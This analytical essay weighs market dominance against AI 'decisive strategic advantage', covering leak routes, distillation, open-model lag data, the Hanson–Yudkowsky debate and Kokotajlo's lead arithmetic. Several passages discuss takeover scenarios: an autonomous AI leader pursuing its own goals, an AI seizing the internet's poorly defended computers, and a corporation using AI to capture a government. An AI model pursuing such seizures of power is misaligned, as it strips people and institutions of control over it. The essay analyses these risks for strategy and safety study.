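# Market Dominance as an Analogy for AI Strategic Dominance, and Its Limits

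## What is being compared, and how to test the comparison

Market dominance is a firm's lasting ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. Writers on AI strategy ask the related question of whether the developer with the best AI system, or the system itself, could reach a position that nobody else can challenge. Many answer by citing companies, arguing either that an AI leader would lose its lead as Nokia and Kodak lost their markets, or that it would keep its lead as Google kept its market. Both arguments assume that AI leaders gain and lose their leads for the same reasons that firms gain and lose markets, and neither addresses what a leader could do with its position while it lasted.

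The strategic counterpart of market dominance is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition: "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may take far more than being able to threaten its destruction. Market dominance falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage, since even Nokia at its height could not forbid Apple to make a phone.

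An idea from the research organisation RAND lies between the two. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase for a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He treats this advantage as a capacity that comes from unequal resources, separate from any intention to use it. Entrenchment is the broader term for a lead's tendency to become harder to overturn because of its own effects, whether or not it becomes decisive.

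A lead in AI can be measured in several ways. A capability lead is how much better the leader's best AI system is than its nearest rival's, whether or not either is on sale. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. An idea lead is how many useful discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks, and it shrinks when discoveries leak through publication, products, staff moves, imitation or theft. One measure can grow while another stays the same. Suppose the follower is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, the leader's system is eight times as good.

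### Three kinds of leader

How well the analogy holds depends heavily on who leads in AI. A selling developer is a company that leads in AI and makes its money by selling access, subject to law, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Probably no such company has market dominance now. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along AI's supply chain, reports that the use of frontier models is spread over about a dozen providers, with a concentration index near 1,150. On the usual scale, a market with one seller scores 10,000 and a market with twelve equal sellers scores about 833. Concentration is higher among the suppliers of inputs.

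A state-run project is an AI effort that a government owns or directs and backs with its powers. Those powers could give the project advantages that no company could gain by making a better product. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a proposed US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that might in time absorb the private developers. The makers of the most advanced chips could sell to it first, or even exclusively, and the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

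An autonomous AI leader is a leading AI system that pursues its own goals instead of its owner's. Bostrom's concept covers this case as well as the others. RAND's companion post, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes the possible holder as an AI system or the actor controlling it. Such a system would have no shareholders to satisfy and would need customers only if selling served its goals.

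The leader can also change from one kind of actor to another. A government may take over a developer that sells its AI, or a developer may lose control of its system. An argument that held for the company can then suddenly stop applying, even though the model, the data centre and the size of the lead have not changed.

### Two arguments from business

Set out with its premises, the overtaking argument runs as follows.

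1. Firms that looked unassailable have repeatedly lost their markets to imitators or to newcomers with better products.
2. An AI leader would face imitators and newcomers in the same way.
3. So rivals will overtake an AI leader too.

The persistence argument has the same shape and the opposite conclusion.

1. The largest technology firms have kept their positions, because users, data and profits help to bring in more of one another.
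2. AI development has the same feedback loops, perhaps stronger ones.
3. So an AI leader will keep its position.

Each has a version that starts from AI itself. Kokotajlo (2019) wrote *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to dispute an argument he had heard several times, that one project could hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, so progress should spread over many projects and factions, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. He later added that he had made "a big mistake" in his own argument.

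In support of persistence, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI advantages compound over time, and that the cost of computing has already left five companies in control of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) gives a reason: training a frontier model takes so much computing that most organisations cannot try, while specialists who build something narrower struggle to reach the market. The barrier to entry is real, but an oligopoly of five is hard to reconcile with the dozen providers who shared the market a year later. And although a high cost of entry keeps out newcomers, it does not determine which of the existing rivals will win.

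In both arguments the second premise does most of the work, and nearly all the evidence that people bring goes to the first.

### How long firms stay on top

In the best-known cases, the dominant firm was overtaken. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, collected a set of these cases in 2019 to argue against predictions of permanent monopoly in technology. Nokia had 38.6% of world handset sales at the end of 2009 and 8.2% at the start of 2012. Myspace drew 73.4% of visits to social networks in early 2008, and its market share was around 30% by the end of 2009. But the Cato Institute picked these firms because they fell, and its own figures also include Google, which had not fallen and had 92% of web searches worldwide. Kodak can support either side, because a rival technology did beat it, but only after most of a century. It sold over 90% of American film around 1920, still had about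 90% in 1976, and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

Statistics on whole economies avoid that selection problem, and they point somewhat towards persistence. *The State of UK Competition Report April 2022* (2022), from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, counts how many of an industry's ten largest firms were already in the top ten three years earlier, and finds that the largest firms held their places for longer than they used to. The CMA's *The State of UK Competition Report 2024* (2024) puts the rise in markups, the margin of price over cost, at around 10% in Great Britain over 25 years, less than in the United States. The European Commission's *Protecting competition in a changing world* (2024) reports that in the EU the gap between leaders and followers in productivity and profits has widened, and leaders' market shares move less. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*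 (Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019, defines markets more narrowly and counts linked firms as one group. It finds that leaders' exposure to challenge was fairly stable overall, with some signs of decline. So leaders probably last a little longer than they did a generation ago, but they are still overtaken. The record supports each argument in part. It is better evidence that leaders are eventually overtaken than that this happens by any particular date, and the timing matters a good deal if a leader could do something irreversible in the meantime.

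### Testing by mechanism

Sytsma observes that both sides of this debate rely on competing intuitions, with no shared way to tell a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one. He advises governments to make strategy depend on the mechanism at work. The same advice applies to the comparison with business, where a result carries over to AI only if the mechanism that produced it also operates in the AI case. To test this, one has to find out what produced the business result, what conditions that mechanism needed, and whether the AI leader in question meets them.

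Xerox, another of the Cato Institute's cases, had nearly the whole photocopier market in 1970, 59% in 1976 and 54% in 1978. Its patents ran out, and IBM, Canon and others entered the market with smaller and cheaper machines. Xerox's loss of market share depended on a law that ended its exclusive rights, firms able to copy the technology, and customers free to buy elsewhere. An AI developer that sells its products also has customers who can leave. But if it protects its methods by keeping them secret, that protection has no fixed expiry date, so this part of the comparison fails. A state-run project funded from a defence budget has no customers to lose.

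Internet Explorer fell for different reasons. Microsoft's browser had nearly 88% of the market in 2001, and many companies built their websites to suit it, which made other browsers worse to use. As late as 2006, Pai-Ling Yin, a professor at Harvard Business School, judged the contest over. By 2019, Google's Chrome had about 64%. The Cato Institute credits this to Microsoft's complacency, which left it little reason to innovate, and to Google's search engine, which gave Google a way to reach Microsoft's users. Applying this case to AI would require showing that the AI leader would also become complacent and that some challenger would already have a product in a related market through which it could reach the leader's users.

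"Leaders get overtaken" and "giants persist" are therefore each summaries of several processes with different requirements. For example, network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, help entrench a firm but do nothing for a leader without users.

The test can show that a mechanism fails to carry over to AI, but not that the opposite outcome will follow. A state-run project may have no customers to lose and still fall behind because a rival government steals its designs. AI may also have mechanisms with no close counterpart among firms, which a search through business history will not reveal.

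### The problem of range

Even if the right mechanism has been found, it may never have operated under the conditions that an AI leader would create. Nearly all business data come from firms that were subject to law. Courts enforced their contracts, police kept them from seizing a rival's factory, and regulators watched the largest of them. Such data cannot show the effect of a condition that is present in every case. For example, figures on how long firms stay in the top ten cannot show how long they would stay there without courts.

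Case histories also offer few examples of unregulated dominance, mainly old trading companies that had their own armies. A&P (once America's leading grocery chain), Kodak, Xerox, Microsoft and Apple's iTunes all faced antitrust suits or investigations. The Cato Institute attributes their decline to better products and changing technology. That may well be right, but we can't observe how these businesses would have fared without regulation.

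Evidence from market dominance applies to a developer that sells AI as long as courts can make it comply with the law. It mostly doesn't apply to a state-run project, because the project's foreign rivals have no court that could restrain it. If the leader is an autonomous AI, whether it would obey the law is one of the open questions.

Such a leader would also fall outside the range because every firm in the record consists of human beings. This point came up in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very fast and leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson wanted to rely on models of growth that thousands of economists had vetted over decades. Yudkowsky answered that the economists' professional experience "is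 entirely about humans", and that he expected their standards to work only for humans.

Hanson disagreed that this disqualified the models. He said economists usually assume agents who are selfish, make no mistakes and keep every deal, so to a first approximation an AI and a person are the same in their models. He argued that selfish agents can still cooperate if they have institutions to enforce their bargains, and that AIs would want to preserve the institutions that kept the peace among them. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree on new arrangements that left humans out.

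Hanson is right that a model doesn't fail merely because its agents are artificial. But his reply holds only if the institutions exist and the strongest party still needs them. Firms have nearly always operated within such institutions and needed them, so their history can't show whether his reply would hold for an AI that didn't.

### Hanson's list of factors

Early in the same debate, in a post of 16 November 2008 called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson set out the considerations that should decide such questions. He asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or a cell phone, and to consider how much better the best firm will be than the second best or the average. He listed fifteen factors that affect the answer, and Yudkowsky added eight in the comments. Hanson then edited his list to include many of Yudkowsky's suggestions,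 so the printed version is partly joint work and antitrust appears under both names.

| | Widens the winner's margin | Narrows it | Depends on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Unequal resources; cumulative advantage; resources that are cheap to grab and defend; long effort before the result counts; lumpy design; legal barriers to sharing | Dependence on others' inputs; information leaks; shared standards; antitrust; separate niches | Number of competitors; deals to share gains; sensitivity of demand to quality; network effects |
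| Yudkowsky | Differently designed competitors; recursivity; exclusive control of resources | Trust-busting; binding compacts; shared values; lack of ambition; winners that split into many | |

The persistence argument depends on cumulative advantage, which means that earlier wins help a competitor win again. In business this usually works through money, as the winner's profits fund the next round. Information leaks shrink the winner's lead, since the more competitors can learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best. Dependence on others' inputs also shrinks it. When a winner has to buy from other firms, some of its gains go to them. Antitrust differs in needing an outsider, or the other competitors acting together, with the power to stop one party from winning too much.

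Design is "lumpy" when quality depends on a few crucial choices. If there are only three or four, one team can get every one right, whereas luck and skill tend to average out across competitors over thousands of small choices.

Two of Yudkowsky's additions matter most here. Recursivity is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next effort. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its abilities to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. Exclusive control is about whether the leader's use of a resource deprives the follower of it. More than one actor can use a good design, unless patents prevent it, but computing power can be taken from rivals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. When a firm invents a better process,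 its rivals still have their factories and can try to catch up, whereas an AI leader that took its rivals' computers would remove their means of catching up.

Yudkowsky wrote that he agreed with all of Hanson's factors, but the two disagreed about how much weight each deserved. Yudkowsky focused mostly on differences in design, recursivity, and the part of cumulative advantage that comes from a system improving itself. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams who build tools for their own use, like UberTool, the imaginary company he had opened the debate with.

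Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. The gains from farming and industry spread much less unequally, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because of shared standards.

By December Hanson had narrowed the dispute to two items on the list, lumpiness and leaks, which he now discussed as architecture and content. Architecture is the most important and least modular part of a system, and content is its many small separable features. If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share both the content and the standards for it, then the whole industry may grow very fast without any single project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a series of deep architectural insights that others lacked. Twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply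 it about a million times, and Hanson thought even that was far too little for the takeover that Yudkowsky feared. He had seen no sign of such a series in AI research.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence from biology. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees do not equal one human, so some changes in the design of a mind must matter far more than their size suggests. He also objected to Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't pull away from one another than that they won't, as a group, pull away from humans. The comparison with business covers only the gap between a leader and its rivals. Even if AI systems stay evenly matched, they might all leave people far behind.

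Neither man changed the other's mind very much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson still held that most innovation consists of many small steps with an occasional large one, and that we should expect AI progress to look the same. He thought a sudden, local takeoff was possible but that many people overestimated its probability. He also named evidence that would change his view: examples of single large innovations that transformed a system's performance, and proof of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

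## How rivals catch up: imitation, leaks and cheaper second attempts

Hanson doubted that an AI leader would run away from its rivals, largely because he expected its discoveries to leak. Discoveries leak by several routes, some of which exist only while the leader publishes or sells something. A leader that stops doing both can close those routes and still lose its secrets through the others, so it matters which routes account for most of the leaks.

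### Routes from the leader to its rivals

When a company publishes a discovery, all its rivals can learn it at once. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call Google the obvious candidate for AI monopolist at that time, since it also had the money and the data centres. But OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

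Many developers now also publish open-weight models, posting a trained model's parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. Followers release most of these models, which lets other followers catch up with the best of them even if the leader releases nothing. It is unclear whether this will continue. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, developers now take longer to post the weights after announcing a model, and the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety reviews to commercial ones. Meta posted the weights of its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed, while OpenAI went back to posting weights with gpt-oss.

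Rivals can also learn from a company that publishes and sells nothing, by hiring its staff. An engineer who changes employers brings along what the previous employer learned, including which experiments failed. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI at the frontier. Governments have tried to stop this by law. Kokotajlo recalls that England banned the export of its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs still got blueprints and expertise out of the country. He expects an AI project to leak less, because one organisation can keep a secret more easily than a whole economy can.

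Rivals can also study the product, but only if the leader sells it or at least uses it in public. A working product proves that something is possible, which saves rivals from wasting years on things that aren't. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, four months later. Open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives both intervals and notes that R1 did not fully catch up. We can't tell from the dates how much DeepSeek learned from o1 and how much it would have worked out anyway. Selling access online reveals less than selling an object. A rival can take a photocopier apart, but it can't see Google's ranking algorithm by using the search engine.

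Distillation gets around that difficulty. A follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. This works only while the leader lets outsiders use the model. Business history has no close equivalent. In late July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were distilling American models illicitly, and hinted at bans and sanctions. According to @IT, the developers base their objections on their terms of service because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights.

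Distillation may not transfer all of a leading model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, partly on 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. They found it the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber work, but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. Distillation could have this effect if the leading models refuse the hardest hacking requests, because a follower would then have no answers to those requests to train on.

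Theft, like staff moves, doesn't depend on the leader selling or publishing anything. With stolen weights, a follower can run the leader's current model as soon as it has the chips, but it doesn't learn how to make the next one. It might learn that from stolen research notes if it has people who can use them, but this takes time. Kokotajlo points out that the USSR had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. In a fast-moving field, stolen source code could be out of date before the thief's engineers understood it.

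Finally, rivals can make the same discovery independently. Secrecy can't prevent this, because they need no contact with the leader. How quickly they succeed depends on how many capable people are working on the problem, how much computing power they have, and whether the discovery was an obvious next step.

A leader that stops publishing and selling therefore keeps rivals from reading its research, studying its products or distilling its models. They can still hire its staff, steal its secrets or rediscover its methods. In the best-known business cases, the firms that rivals overtook all sold their products, so how quickly they fell is fair evidence about a developer that sells AI but poor evidence about a project that doesn't. A state-run project can classify its work and make it a crime for staff to take secrets to a competitor, so its rivals would have to rely mainly on theft and rediscovery.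 An autonomous AI leader would have no staff of its own to lose, but the people who built it would still know how they did it.

### Why the second attempt costs less

Goldstein and Salib argue that training the world's best AI model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. They use this to argue against the view that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.

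They give two reasons. First, better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, that training costs halve every eight months. If the cost of laying rail had fallen that fast in the 19th century, they say, a competitor could have built a second line a few years after the first for much less money, and the railways would not have been an especially harmful monopoly. Second, performance rises with computing power according to a very flat power law, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. A follower can therefore save most of the money the leader spends by accepting slightly lower quality.

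If the price halves every eight months, it falls by only about 40% in six months, so a follower would still pay about 60% of what the leader paid for the same performance. Under the power law, if doubling performance takes a thousand times the computing power, a model 10% worse than the leader's needs about 35% of the leader's computing power. With both effects together, a follower that accepts 90% of the performance the leader had six months ago pays about a fifth of what the leader paid. The claim therefore works best for followers that are willing to accept slightly worse performance as well as a delay.

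Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, a much better model than GPT-4. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3. But V3 came out 21 months later, and at one halving every eight months, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 would have fallen to about $16 million by then anyway. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research DeepSeek did to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for around $5 million.

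The second half of that answer is true because DeepSeek published a paper on how it built V3. If a leader publishes nothing, a follower has to pay to repeat the research or steal it. Fast following is therefore cheap partly because leaders publish their methods, which they can stop doing.

Better algorithms make it cheaper for everyone to match past performance, but they don't necessarily bring followers closer to the leader, who can use them too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. The company has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

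For a market this may be all that matters. A customer who can't afford the best model can wait for a cheap one, and the leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no cheap model can do yet. In a conflict, the side with the worse model may not be able to wait. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix their systems, before anyone can download a similarly capable model without safeguards. If the attacker had the better model, the same few months would help the attacker, and by the time the defender caught up half a year later, the attack might already have succeeded.

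Goldstein and Salib's essay is about market power, and they write that their arguments show little about other kinds of power or where such power will lie. They describe a possible future in which AI companies are immensely powerful despite earning very thin margins.

### How long AI leads last now

The leading AI model changes often. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and 17 models took first place on it between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days. Before that period, GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

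But this tally counts models, and a company often replaces its own leading model. Counted by company, some leads since GPT-4 have lasted about half a year. OpenAI held first place for 194 days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Epoch AI's list of record scores, combined with the dates in the tally, shows OpenAI leading again from April to October 2025 with o3, o3-pro and then GPT-5. The tally also treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

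Most other measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can test both. The usual method is to take the best open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson did this for Epoch AI in May 2026, using its general index, and AISI did something similar for cyber skills. Newer figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a cyber version of Epoch's index, and from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averages 18 separate benchmarks.

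| Measured by | What was compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open model on each day from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Dborin | Best open models on 18 benchmarks, to June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on the cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
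| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch's four-month figure is generous to open models, because Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up if the closed model's advantage over it isn't statistically significant. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. They also found that the capability gap on any given day averaged 8 points on the index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress.

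A lead that looks small in months can look larger in index points. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, as high as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago the leaders passed the follower's present position. It equals the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present position only if both keep to the same pace.

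The trend in the lag is harder to establish than its size. Dborin's title comes from a single index on which the gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe that projection, and when he repeated the exercise on all 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat. On that date, the best open model was still three months behind by Raschka's count. An open model can already win on individual tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for the whole period, because each benchmark reflects the time in which it was made.

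AISI found that open models' lag behind closed ones in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. On short tasks that test a single skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3's poor results on exploits suggest that open models hadn't done so by the summer.

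The true lag may be longer than most of these numbers. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The likely reason is that open developers tune their models harder to the public tests. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of the model.

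The larger problem is that nearly all these figures are for released models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A leader that kept its best system private would appear to be losing its lead on every measure above while actually extending it. The measurements are good evidence about what customers can buy, but they would not be evidence about a state-run project or an autonomous AI leader, which might never release anything.

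### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued that a fairly short lead could be enough to take over the world. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he imagined what the Germany of 1939 would have done to the world of 1910. No country got that far ahead of its contemporaries, because there were always several advanced powers keeping one another in check. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it would take between 0.3 and 3 years, and a lead of that length is much easier to get.

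Kokotajlo thought a project could keep its discoveries secret for long enough, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which he expected to speed up less than the technology. The project could also go for a while without selling anything. DeepMind, for example, was then losing something like a billion dollars a year at its parent company's expense. He put the chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if Christiano was right about the future.

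Kokotajlo admits that he's no historian, and the 30-year threshold is a guess. The arithmetic in his illustrative scenario is also too favourable. He equates the leader's remaining six-month advantage, down from a year, with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which would require a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. With his own figures of 10 to 100 times, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and most of that range is below the 30-year threshold.

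In January 2021 he published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), which corrected a more serious mistake that none of his critics had caught. He had confused the idea lead with the clock-time lead.

Suppose every project keeps all its ideas secret, and the more ideas a project has, the faster it finds new ones. The leader's lead in ideas then grows, while its lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the leader and the follower to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows because the first car is always going faster, but the second car reaches every point on the road three seconds after the first.

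Most of what an AI project knows comes from outside, so it is unlike a car that speeds up only by its own engine. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public research, which he likens to a strong wind blowing on both the leader's car and the follower's. The wind speeds up both at once, so the follower covers the distance between them in much less time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a stock of secret ideas that once gave a three-year lead gives a lead of 0.3 years.

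How much the lead shrinks depends on how much of the relevant progress the leader makes by itself. In an invented example, public research yields 100 useful ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, a lead of three years. The leader's progress then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year. It finds some share of these itself and keeps them secret, and the rest are public. The follower has only the public ideas and finds none of its own, an assumption that favours the leader.

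| Share of progress the leader makes itself | Public ideas per year | Clock-time lead just after the speed-up | Idea lead two years later | Clock-time lead two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 4 months | 500 | 7 months |
| 30% | 700 | 5 months | 900 | 15 months |
| 90% | 100 | 3 years | 2,100 | 21 years |

With a 10% share, the leader's stock of secret ideas grows by two thirds in two years, but its clock-time lead still falls from three years to seven months. By Kokotajlo's own rule, a leader in a world moving ten times faster needs a three-year lead, so seven months is far too short. With a 30% share, the leader would need six years to regain its original lead. With 90%, public research is no faster than before, so the follower gains nothing from the speed-up and falls further behind every year. If the follower also made nearly all its progress in-house, the lead would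 stay at three years, as in the example of the two cars.

Kokotajlo gives more weight to the middle case. He thinks a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The table doesn't support this, but it assumes that ideas accumulate at a constant rate. His guess holds only if the leader's secret ideas help it find further ones faster than the follower can, and if that feedback is strong enough.

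It also matters whether the leader is a government or a company. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He had doubts about smaller entities such as companies. A company that hoards its discoveries gives up the income from selling them, and rivals that sell theirs may outspend it. A government can raise the money through taxes. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a corporation that used its technology to help it take over the US government from inside, through lobbying and activism, rather than one at war with the United States.

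A reader asked in the comments whether the ability to take over should depend on the idea lead instead of clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If the reader is right, the correction matters much less, because the idea lead grows in every row of the table. Both probably matter. What the leader can do to a rival depends on what it has that the rival lacks, and the clock-time lead is how long it has to act. A leader seven months ahead with 500 secret ideas might be able to do more to a rival than one three years ahead with 300, but it would have much less time to do it.

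Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because he expects the technology to outpace leaks and spying. The measured leads of three to seven months don't settle the question. They are near the bottom of his range of 0.3 to 3 years. By his 30-year threshold, a seven-month lead would be enough only if progress were already about 50 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, and a three-month lead only if it were about 120 times faster. These figures also measure leads in clock time rather than in ideas, and nobody outside a company can count the useful ideas it has kept to itself.

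## How sales and investment reinforce a lead

A company that sells its AI gives rivals a product to study and distil, but it also gains users and income. Both can help it build a better model, which brings in more of each. The persistence argument relies on such loops. In AI, the main ones work through the cost of training, the data users supply, and the reinvestment of income in chips and data centres. Each stops under different conditions, so a leader may benefit from one but not the others.

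### Spreading the cost of training

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, while answering one more question costs very little. A company with more customers therefore needs less revenue from each to cover its training costs. It can cut its price and attract more customers, which lowers the training cost per customer further.

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that this makes machine learning a natural monopoly. Economists write the condition for this as follows:

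C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a quantity Q, which two firms would split into Q1 and Q2.

Goldstein and Salib, who reject the claim for AI, illustrate the definition with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. No second firm builds a factory, because competition would then push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither firm would recover what it paid for its factory.

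Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examine concentration across the whole AI supply chain, which they divide into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They think a small group of entrenched companies controls what applications run on, even though new applications appear all the time. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, and a few firms dominate important parts of chip production. Narechania and Sitaraman regard open-source models as an imperfect substitute for other competition. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, claim more narrowly that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly and may have vast markets.

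Goldstein and Salib's main counterargument is also based on the size of those markets. They say a high fixed cost excludes competitors only if it is high compared with demand. By their rough figures for 2025, GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, answering users' questions cost OpenAI about $5 billion, and the company expected over $13 billion in revenue. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and once looked like natural monopolies, but turned out not to be.

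AI can meet the definition of a natural monopoly and still have room for several companies. Goldstein and Salib's figures meet it because one company could serve all those customers for $6 billion, whereas two would spend a total of $7 billion, since each would have to train a model. But if the two shared the customers equally, each would spend $3.5 billion and take in $6.5 billion. Even if competition cut prices by a third, both would make money.

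Scale protects the leader well against small companies that try to match its model exactly, but poorly against fast followers. A rival with a tenth of the leader's customers that wanted an equally good model just as soon would pay $1 billion for training and $0.5 billion for answering questions, making each answer 2.5 times as expensive as the leader's. If it instead released a slightly worse model a few months later and spent a fifth as much on training, each answer would cost only about 17% more than the leader's.

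The two sides are partly describing different markets. Vipra and Korinek's claim is about the most capable models, while Goldstein and Salib include every model good enough to take customers from the best one. They add that customers have different tastes, so someone may prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both. This is a good reason to doubt that a single company will dominate the market. It matters less for strategic dominance, where having the best model may be an advantage even if most customers are happy with the second best.

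Events since 2024 have mostly supported Goldstein and Salib's argument. They note that the case for natural monopoly predates reasoning models and DeepSeek. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman acknowledged that DeepSeek, a small firm with a fraction of the resources, had caught the American giants "flat footed". Prices have also fallen, which is hard to reconcile with monopoly. OpenAI initially charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, and later charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model.

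The loop depends on customers, so a state-run project that sells nothing can't use it in this form. Such a project can still spread its training costs over the government's own uses, and an autonomous AI leader could spread its own over its copies. Neither has to compete on price, but extra use brings in no revenue.

### Data from users

People who use an AI product produce conversations and corrections that its developer can train on. A better model attracts more users, who produce more data. Narechania argued that the first application in a market gets more recent and more relevant data than any competitor can.

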